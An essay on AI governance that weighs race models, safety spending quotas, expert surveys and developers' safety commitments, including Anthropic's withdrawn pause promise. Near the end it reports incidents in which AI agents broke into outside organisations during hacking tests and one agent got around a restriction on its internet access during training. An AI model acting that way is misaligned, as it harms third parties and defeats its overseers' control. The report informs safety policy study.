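A rule that binds every developer can still leave most of the danger in place if it lets them race. Gan also tried making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, while leaving it free to choose its speed. The labs raced faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, it was 4.1%.

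A rule that binds only one of two companies working together can also backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a company that makes a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a weak minimum safety standard applies only to the second company, the first can spend less on safety and leave the second to make up the difference, and the finished product may be less safe than with no rule. Suitable minimum standards for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to do its share.

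Punishing every unsafe developer may not always be best. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), which uses another race model, reports that unconditional penalties can reduce social welfare in some short races. It proposes instead a binding agreement among developers who want to be safe, with penalties for signatories who break it. This avoids punishing people for harmless risks, but it leaves out the developer who refuses to sign, who may be the one able to undercut the rest.

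### Would developers be careful anyway?

A company that sells unsafe products can lose customers, damage its reputation and face legal action. Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, the drug industry is an example of a common standard working, since one company can't gain an advantage by skipping the trials that its rivals have to run.

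Customer choice and the threat of lawsuits do less to make AI safe than they do for other products. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complicated system is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who aren't customers, including future generations. Liability is also limited to what a company can pay. For a company worth $500 billion, a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion is no worse financially than one that costs $500 billion, because either would bankrupt it. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites social media as a warning, since healthy competition among companies has not prevented the mass spread of addictive content.

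Some safety is in a developer's own interest. Another point in the LessWrong discussion was that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be of any use. In the two-team example, suppose that precautions up to 0.2 do not slow a team down. The runner-up then has no reason to go below 0.2, so the leader can raise its precautions from 0.3 to 0.5 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 50%. For the leader to be completely safe, the precautions that don't slow a team down would have to reach 0.7. The objection therefore works only if nearly all the safety that matters is also good for business, which is hardest to believe of protection against a rare catastrophe.

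### Does talk of a race help to start one?

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, assumed for much of their paper that companies care only about profit. They didn't believe this, and they warned that treating companies that way can be self-fulfilling. If each developer expects the others to cut corners, it has less reason not to do the same.

They also doubted that being first is always valuable, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and AI development may have no finishing line. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) makes a similar case against governments that drop safeguards to win a race between countries. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to sacrifice permanent safety for such a temporary lead. This is a good argument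 against expecting to keep a lead. But in the 2013 model a narrow gap also makes undercutting tempting, so the shrinking gap would make it harder for a leader to stay safe without a rule.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

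The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In later, exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

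The players risked only a setback to themselves, and they weren't running AI companies. Still, if people react more to their rivals than to the danger, telling developers that they are falling behind could well make them less careful. Assuring each developer that its rivals are taking precautions would help, and a common standard can do that if developers believe the others will obey it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They compare racing, in which both firms always race, with pacing, in which a leader may wait for safety knowledge and its rival to catch up. If the danger is low enough, only racing is stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by departing from it. If the danger is high enough, only pacing is stable, and the firms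 can hold back without any law. In between, both patterns are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In one of their examples from this middle range, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 times its initial profit if it races, and 0.3396 times if it slows down for a while and its rival keeps racing. By their formulas, two level firms would earn 0.4 each if both kept pace with safety. So both firms would rather go slowly together than race, but neither wants to slow down alone.

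A penalty for cutting corners could lead companies to be careful with less trust in each other, even if they become no more virtuous. Askell and colleagues reason that a company will be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being careful is worth 4 to a company if its rival is also careful and 0 if it isn't, while cutting corners is worth 3 against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one. The company should then be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. A fine of 1 for cutting corners, applied to both companies, lowers that threshold to one-third.

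The objection is partly right. A race isn't inevitable, and careless talk may bring one about, but that doesn't make a common standard unnecessary. Where a race may or may not happen, a standard gives developers a reason to expect that it won't. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that firms care only about losing their own profits, so a risk of disaster low enough that firms will only race may still be far too high for everyone else.

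### Can a careful developer do more good by leading?

Some developers say that since somebody is going to build AGI, it should be someone who takes the danger seriously. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) cites statements by OpenAI and Anthropic in discussing the idea that safety-minded companies should lead so that others with different goals don't. The 2013 model gives this idea some support, because a longer lead lets the winner be safer.

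But the lead has to be large. In the earlier example, the leading team was 0.3 ahead, enmity was 1 and the chance of disaster was 70%. Suppose a careful newcomer joins that race and gets 0.1 ahead of the old leader. The old leader is now close enough to win by taking less care, so the newcomer can't go above a safety level of 0.1 without risking its lead. The chance of disaster rises to 90%, however much the newcomer cares about safety. To improve on the original race, the newcomer would have to be more than 0.3 ahead, or get on well enough with the old leader to bring the enmity between them below a third.

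Similarly, in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four, with the other assumptions unchanged. A careful company that enters the race has to do enough good to make up for the extra competition.

A developer that carries the duty might reduce the danger even if its rivals do not. It could discover safety methods and give them to its rivals, or show a sceptical government that precautions are practical. It could also promise to leave the race in the right circumstances. OpenAI said in 2018 that it would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Such a promise reduces the danger only if the company keeps it and its rivals expect it to.

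A developer that wants to lead for the sake of safety should be especially keen on a common standard. In the last example, a minimum of 0.5 for all three teams would let the newcomer choose 0.6 instead of 0.1 and still win, reducing the chance of disaster from 90% to 40%. A developer that asks people to trust its good intentions but opposes any rule that would also bind its rivals is rejecting the help it would need to act on those intentions.

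## Would the duty be to do research or to take precautions?

The race models represent safety as a number, so a regulator can require a level of 0.5, but a real standard has to specify what developers must do. People who want every developer to "work on safety" may want each one to research how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. Or they may want each one to take precautions with its own system, such as testing it before release, guarding it against theft and stopping work if it proves too dangerous.

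Doing safety research doesn't guarantee that a company takes precautions, or vice versa. A company could publish excellent papers on why AI systems deceive people and then release an untested model. Another might never discover anything, but use tests designed by others and withdraw any model that failed them.

According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), governments at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit recognised that frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced systems, are responsible for ensuring that their systems are safe. That is a duty to take precautions, since a developer could fulfil it without adding to what others know.

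### One institute for everybody?

If somebody publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, every developer can use it without repeating the work. So there is a good case for letting one specialised institute do the research for everybody. The Singularity Institute had roughly this in mind in 2001, when it planned to supply the theory of Friendliness and help other projects apply it. Similarly, hardly any surgeons do research on bacteria, though all of them have to scrub before an operation.

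Developers can't delegate precautions to one another, because one company's tests don't make a competitor's model any safer. A company can hire outside testers, but it still has to hand over the model, act on the results and accept the delay.

The argument covers who could do the research most efficiently, but not who will pay for it. If everybody can use the results, each developer has a reason to wait for somebody else to produce them. The Institute admitted in 2010 that it was too small to do all the necessary work. More than a decade later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

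### What an outside institute would lack

In 2001 a theorist could study the goals of an imaginary AI with pen and paper, but finding out whether an unreleased model behaves differently under test requires access to the model. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that the speed of AI progress is hard for outsiders to judge because most research happens inside the leading companies. This is a serious objection to relying on an institute with no access, but a developer could meet it by letting outsiders in.

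One organisation's safety results may also not apply to another's system. The Institute's work on correctable goals assumed that programmers could find the goals in the code, but a trained neural network contains no list of goals. Even a test that works on one network can give misleading results on another. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that shows no dangerous ability in a test may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. So each developer has to check that a method works on its own system, just as car makers crash-test each new model even though the physics of collisions is well understood.

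Applying other people's safety research also takes skill. If Yudkowsky was even partly right that guidelines help only researchers who could have written them, a developer needs some people who could do safety research, whether or not they publish any.

The remaining reply is that those who profit should pay, because it seems unfair for a charity's donors to fund the safety of products that make other people rich. But a developer can pay for research without doing it, just as a chemical company can pay a specialist to clean up its waste. These replies give developers reasons to study their own systems, open them to outsiders and contribute money, but they don't show that every developer has to make discoveries.

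### A third of the budget

Bengio and colleagues proposed the best-known spending target when they called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This work would include understanding what happens inside a model, reducing bias, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks.

They addressed this target to governments as well as companies, so it wasn't a duty specific to AGI developers. Their demand for precautions did apply to developers. Each frontier developer would have to prove that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits. It would do so in a "safety case", a structured argument like those aviation companies make, with evidence and claims that others can try to refute. Governments would set the limits and have experts examine the argument.

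A duty set as a share of spending grows with the developer, but it measures effort and is a poor measure of results. A start-up with a budget of $3 million could spend $1 million on research that a larger company had already done. A large company could spend billions on useful research and still release a dangerous model.

Few figures exist for how much developers now devote to safety. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research done by AI itself. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company called these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. The company also cautioned that some safety research depends more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic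 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If three-quarters of that went to research, and the July week was typical, safety research used roughly $400 million of computing in those six months. A third of the research computing would have been about $2.2 billion. The three-quarters is a guess based on *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), in which Gan calculates from the same filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending. The rest includes free users and internal use as well as research, so the real amount for research may be lower.

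Gan cites estimates that in 2025 research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending and about half of OpenAI's. Neither estimate separates safety work from other research and development.

### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. It set up a new team, Superalignment, to do the work. The words "to date" fixed the amount. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been 1.25% of the total after four years.

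OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered the 20% of computing power it had promised the team. Those sources may have had grievances, but outsiders couldn't check either side's claims because OpenAI had published no figures on the team's computing use.

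Even a company that kept such a promise might get less from it than the percentage suggests. Gan models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, safety research produces knowledge that lowers all later danger. Half of the learning at the starting level comes from work that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising that share nearly sevenfold, from 5% to a third, makes knowledge accumulate only about 1.8 times as fast.

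In Gan's model, safety spending also lowers the risk more when it comes early. Gan again assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A constant safety share of 14.8%, with customers giving up the difference, lowers it to 58%. A share of 26% early on that later falls back to 5% lowers it to 52%, with customers giving up the same amount. The early share helps more because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. A commitment like OpenAI's, to spend a percentage at any time within four years, gives a company no reason to spend it early.

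If the computing power for safety research comes from capability research rather than from customers, more capable models arrive later and safety researchers have longer to prepare for them. The delay makes the transfer partly a precaution, but it also exposes the company for longer to the dangers of the models it already has. In Gan's baseline, capability research is the better source when it uses more than about 64% of a company's computing power, and Anthropic may be above that level.

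But someone has to decide what counts as safety research. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which also made chatbots much easier to sell. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability research, but a company with a quota to fill would be tempted to count it as safety. Gan tested how much a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. The chosen rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice the regulator could make with that knowledge when safety work didn't also advance capability, but fell up to 5.9 points short when it did.

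These percentages measure safety research, so they wouldn't include some expensive precautions. For example, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay may have cost the company far more than a few extra experiments would have.

### Publishing, opening up and paying in

Dividing the labour works only if researchers share their results, so a duty to do research would need a duty to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) starts from the belief, common among safety researchers, that Anthropic does the most safety research, and uses the volume of publications to compare companies. But a company could score well on this measure by publishing many minor papers while keeping its most useful findings to itself.

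Companies can also have decent reasons for secrecy. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

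A duty to publish therefore needs an exception for dangerous details, but a developer that decides for itself what to withhold can easily stretch that exception. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on what was missing. A common standard could give outside reviewers the same right, so that readers would at least know how much was being withheld.

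With ordinary access, an outside researcher sends questions to a finished model and reads the answers. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require that auditors work on site from the start of development, examine the model's internal workings, and train it further to see what it could do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Such access would remove much of the case for making each developer do its own research, and would also help outsiders examine the developer's precautions.

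Developers could also pay into a common fund. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, should fund safety research. A 1% charge on Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses would have raised about $90 million in the first half of 2026. A small developer would pay very little, and no developer could save money by leaving the research to its rivals. The fund's researchers would still need access to the companies' models, and paying into the fund wouldn't excuse any developer from being careful with its own.

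### What experts wanted in 2023

Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what AGI developers should do, and 51 replied. They described the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) and summarised them in a post, *New Survey*. The respondents worked mainly for AGI developers, universities and nonprofits. They rated 50 statements, 20 of them optional, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

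A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 measures. All but one of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed with seven of the measures, including risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and restrictions on how people use a model.

| Statement about AGI developers | Rank out of 50 |
|---|---|
| They should assess risks before releasing powerful models | 1 |
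| They should use the best available safety and alignment techniques | 7 |
| A significant fraction of their staff should work on safety rather than capabilities | 11 |
| They should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 16 |
| They should publish their strategies for making systems safe | 18 |
| They should give independent researchers access to released models | 38 |
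| They should notify other developers before releasing powerful models | 50 |

The top ten statements were all precautions in a broad sense, including plans for security incidents and reports of accidents. This is only weak evidence that experts preferred precautions to research, because the list contained many more precautions than research proposals. The list included no proposal for a fixed share of spending or a common fund. The statement about staff came closest to a research quota, and nobody disagreed with it.

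The researchers chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and admitted they had probably favoured experts they knew. Two of the 33 who agreed to be named, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, had argued over the Institute's work a decade earlier. Goertzel and Wang aren't on the list, and neither is anyone from a Chinese developer. The sample therefore can't show what AI researchers in general believed, let alone what companies would accept as a binding rule.

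The statements were also short and didn't say when or how a developer should act, which made them easy to agree with, and the researchers suspected that this had raised the scores. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. On average, people at AGI developers agreed more than academics or people at nonprofits did. They seemed to support pausing slightly less, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

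A later survey had similar results on precautions. In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Outside audits and risk assessments before release were again among the favourites, along with reporting incidents and sharing security information. But the researchers asked which measures would work, not which ones every developer has a duty to take.

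### The stronger duty

Precautions are the stronger candidate for a common standard, because they reduce the danger from a developer's own system and no other developer can take them on its behalf. A company can do most of what strangers can reasonably expect of it by taking good precautions with borrowed methods, but not by spending a third of its budget on research and skipping the precautions. A research quota would also leave developers free to race, and in Gan's model of competing labs, racing kept most of the danger in place.

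The best objection to a duty to take precautions is that precautions depend on research. If nobody knows how to control a very capable AI, developers could follow a rule to use the best available methods and still build something disastrous. So the standard should require an acceptable level of risk, and a developer that can't reach it with existing methods would have to wait. A safety case needs good evidence of low risk, but not the proof of safety that Goertzel would say nobody can provide.

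Waiting also gives developers a reason to pay for research, because a company with a valuable model that it can't release will want to know how to make it safe. Some would still hope that a rival would solve the problem first, so a common fund would help. Each developer would have to contribute according to its size and give researchers access to its models.

The Institute could offer to do research for everyone, and for years it more or less did, but it could not take precautions on others' behalf. By 2010 it was doing no practical AGI work, so it had no system of its own that needed precautions.

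## How far have developers bound themselves by promise?

AGI developers have made increasingly detailed promises about safety since 2017, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their own systems. In nearly every case, the company that made the promise decides when it applies and whether to change it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and withdrew that promise in February 2026.

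### How many projects cared about safety?

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project and record its attitude to safety. Seth Baum, of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used only published information, which he found through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and web searches. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, and most of the projects weren't active on safety.

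Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. The researchers had added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the 39 newly listed projects, 24 had already been active in 2017, so most of the apparent growth came from more thorough searching. The researchers therefore also recounted the projects active in 2017.

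| Public position on safety | 2017, first count | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a dedicated safety effort | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Acknowledges the issue but has no dedicated effort | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismisses the concern | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| None found | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The share of projects that showed any engagement with safety hardly changed, from 39% in the 2017 recount to 42% in 2020. Only a quarter of the 2020 projects had a dedicated safety effort. But very few openly rejected the concern, and some of the 38 that said nothing about safety may still have been careful.

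A project needed to do little to count as engaged with safety. OpenCog and NARS both counted, although their leaders, Goertzel and Wang, had rejected the Institute's standard. Susaro, a company near Cambridge, England, also counted, having acknowledged the risks but thought them implausible if people built AGI correctly. The figures measure how many developers took some interest in safety, and far fewer may have accepted a duty.

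The raw count also gives a hobbyist's project the same weight as DeepMind. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, while the largest had over a hundred. In the race model, a careless team endangers everybody only if it can get close to the lead, and most of these projects had little prospect of that. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four largest, were working together on safety research.

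Fitzgerald and colleagues left deep-learning groups out of their census if they didn't explicitly claim to be building AGI, because there were too many to survey one by one. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, later produced the most capable general systems, so the census was least complete in the part of the field that was about to grow fastest. The census also predates Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

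Narrower lists have since replaced the census. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* lists companies that have said, publicly or in answer to a survey, that they intend to build AGI or superintelligence. It includes Anthropic, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI. METR tracks companies' safety policies, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades a few large developers. These lists are more useful for following the leading developers than for finding small, unknown projects.

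### Principles without a test

In January 2017, AI researchers at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", a duty that applied to everyone building such systems.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI were among those who signed the principles, but they signed as individuals. The principles included no test that a company could fail, so a developer could support all of them without changing its plans.

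OpenAI made more specific promises in its Charter of April 2018. It committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging other developers to adopt that research widely. In 2001 the Singularity Institute had intended to do much the same, but OpenAI was also one of the largest AGI projects and could apply the research to its own systems.

The Charter also contained the promise to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to building AGI. Its example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

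A rival seems to have little reason to believe this promise. OpenAI decides whether the other project shares its values and how likely it is to succeed, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. According to Aguirre, OpenAI has also changed its mission from ensuring that AGI benefits humanity to building AGI that is safe and beneficial. A rival's success could fulfil the older mission, but the newer one gives OpenAI a reason to build AGI itself.

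### Who kept the promises made in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 came closer to a common standard. Sixteen companies agreed to them at a summit in Seoul. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on it.

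In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it couldn't keep risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also agreed to publish a safety framework setting out these thresholds and procedures before a summit in France in early 2025.

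The promise to stop is as strong as anything most advocates of a law have asked for. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also withhold information that is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so they don't apply to a company with a weaker model.

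By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. So six of the sixteen had not published the framework they promised, which was the easiest of their commitments to check, some ten months after the deadline.

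The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations joined in February 2025. METR lists two Chinese companies, 01.AI and Minimax, that had agreed to the commitments but published no framework. Twelve companies had published frameworks, including Nvidia and the start-up Magic, but none of them were Chinese.

This is still a large change from 2017. Nearly every leading American developer has now published a policy on the dangers it fears from its own models and how it plans to address them. Outsiders can compare these policies, quote them back to the companies, and notice when a company weakens one.

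### Anthropic takes back a promise

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

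The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describe an escape clause in the earlier versions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic still gave the impression that the promise was binding and did nothing to correct it.

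Anthropic's reason for the change is a classic argument for a common standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

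| What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do anyway | What it thinks every frontier developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections, such as filters and security controls, or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
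| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with security able to resist state-backed theft |
| Do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or speed it up dramatically | Try ambitious security projects, keep and check records of all critical development work, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong case that neither a powerful state nor the company's own insiders could cause a catastrophe with it, and that it is unlikely to cause one by itself |

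The middle column lists things Anthropic can do, while the right-hand column lists the evidence needed to show that they are enough. A company can carry out its own plan in full and still fall short of what it recommends for everybody. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for the first kind of model, but it won't promise to meet all the recommendations unless it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

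If other companies adopt the same condition, each may wait for the rest. Somebody also has to find out what the others are doing before the promise can take effect. A conditional promise is better than none, because rivals then know that their restraint would be matched, but it doesn't commit any company to go first.

There is a decent case for the change. A promise to pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, since it would then have to pause. Williams and Freund think the company could either pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last. The company also kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports, which cover the models it sells and some that it uses internally. It has agreed to match a competitor's better safeguards if it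 has strong evidence that they work and the cost is comparable.

But the promise was supposed to be inconvenient. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, says one aim of that idea is to create "forcing functions", rules that make a company hurry to build its safeguards because it can't proceed without them. A list of goals does this less well, because Anthropic can miss a goal and still train a model, although it will grade its progress publicly.

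Anthropic also gave up the promise because of a danger it expected but had not yet faced. It writes that no developer has yet had to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, but that this seems likely enough to prepare for. METR's *Published company policies* shows four more revisions to the policy between April and July 2026. Such frequent revision is sensible when the technology is moving fast, but it makes the policy harder to rely on.

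It is also unclear how the change fits with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. That promise has no exception for companies with reckless competitors. Anthropic could argue that it still complies, because signatories define their own thresholds and could count only the risk a model adds beyond that of models rivals have already released. If that argument works, the Seoul promise constrains companies much less than it seems to.

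### The companies pause anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work within six months of a February report on Anthropic headlined *The end of voluntary pauses*, published by Transformer, which covers AI policy.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it also stopped some training for two weeks and delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

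Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

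OpenAI then stopped again. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company responded by pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had better safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

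These pauses are good evidence that developers can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI had strong rivals and still gave up weeks of work. Its framework may have helped, because OpenAI had defined a level of danger in advance and then had to say whether its model had reached it. OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September and released it two days later, but kept the full hacking abilities for a small group. The framework seems to have affected how OpenAI released the model more than whether it did.

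However, the pauses mostly followed incidents. A company whose agents are attacking other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, whatever it has promised. A pledge to pause matters most when a model looks dangerous but hasn't yet caused harm, and a rival is about to overtake the company. No company is known to have paused in those circumstances. The pauses were also short or partial, and each company decided for itself when its work was safe enough to resume.

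They did lead to talk of a wider slowdown. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed this was necessary. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. Agreement between two companies can still reduce the danger, but less so if a third large company doesn't join.

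### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

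An outside auditor adds to a framework that a company writes and judges for itself, provided the auditor can examine the models and publish its findings. But all six companies already had frameworks on METR's list, so no developer made its first promise through the accord. The six didn't include Amazon or Microsoft, which had signed at Seoul and published their own frameworks, or any company from outside the United States.

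Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. Trump had vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, so a company that neglected the accord had little reason to fear that he would replace it with a strict law.

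### Grading the companies

Companies that sign the same document can act very differently. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to measure these differences by having a panel of independent experts grade large developers, based on public documents and the companies' survey answers. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

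Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C. The other five, xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received a D or lower. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The companies that have promised most also received the best grades, but the experts took published promises into account when grading, so the two measures aren't independent.

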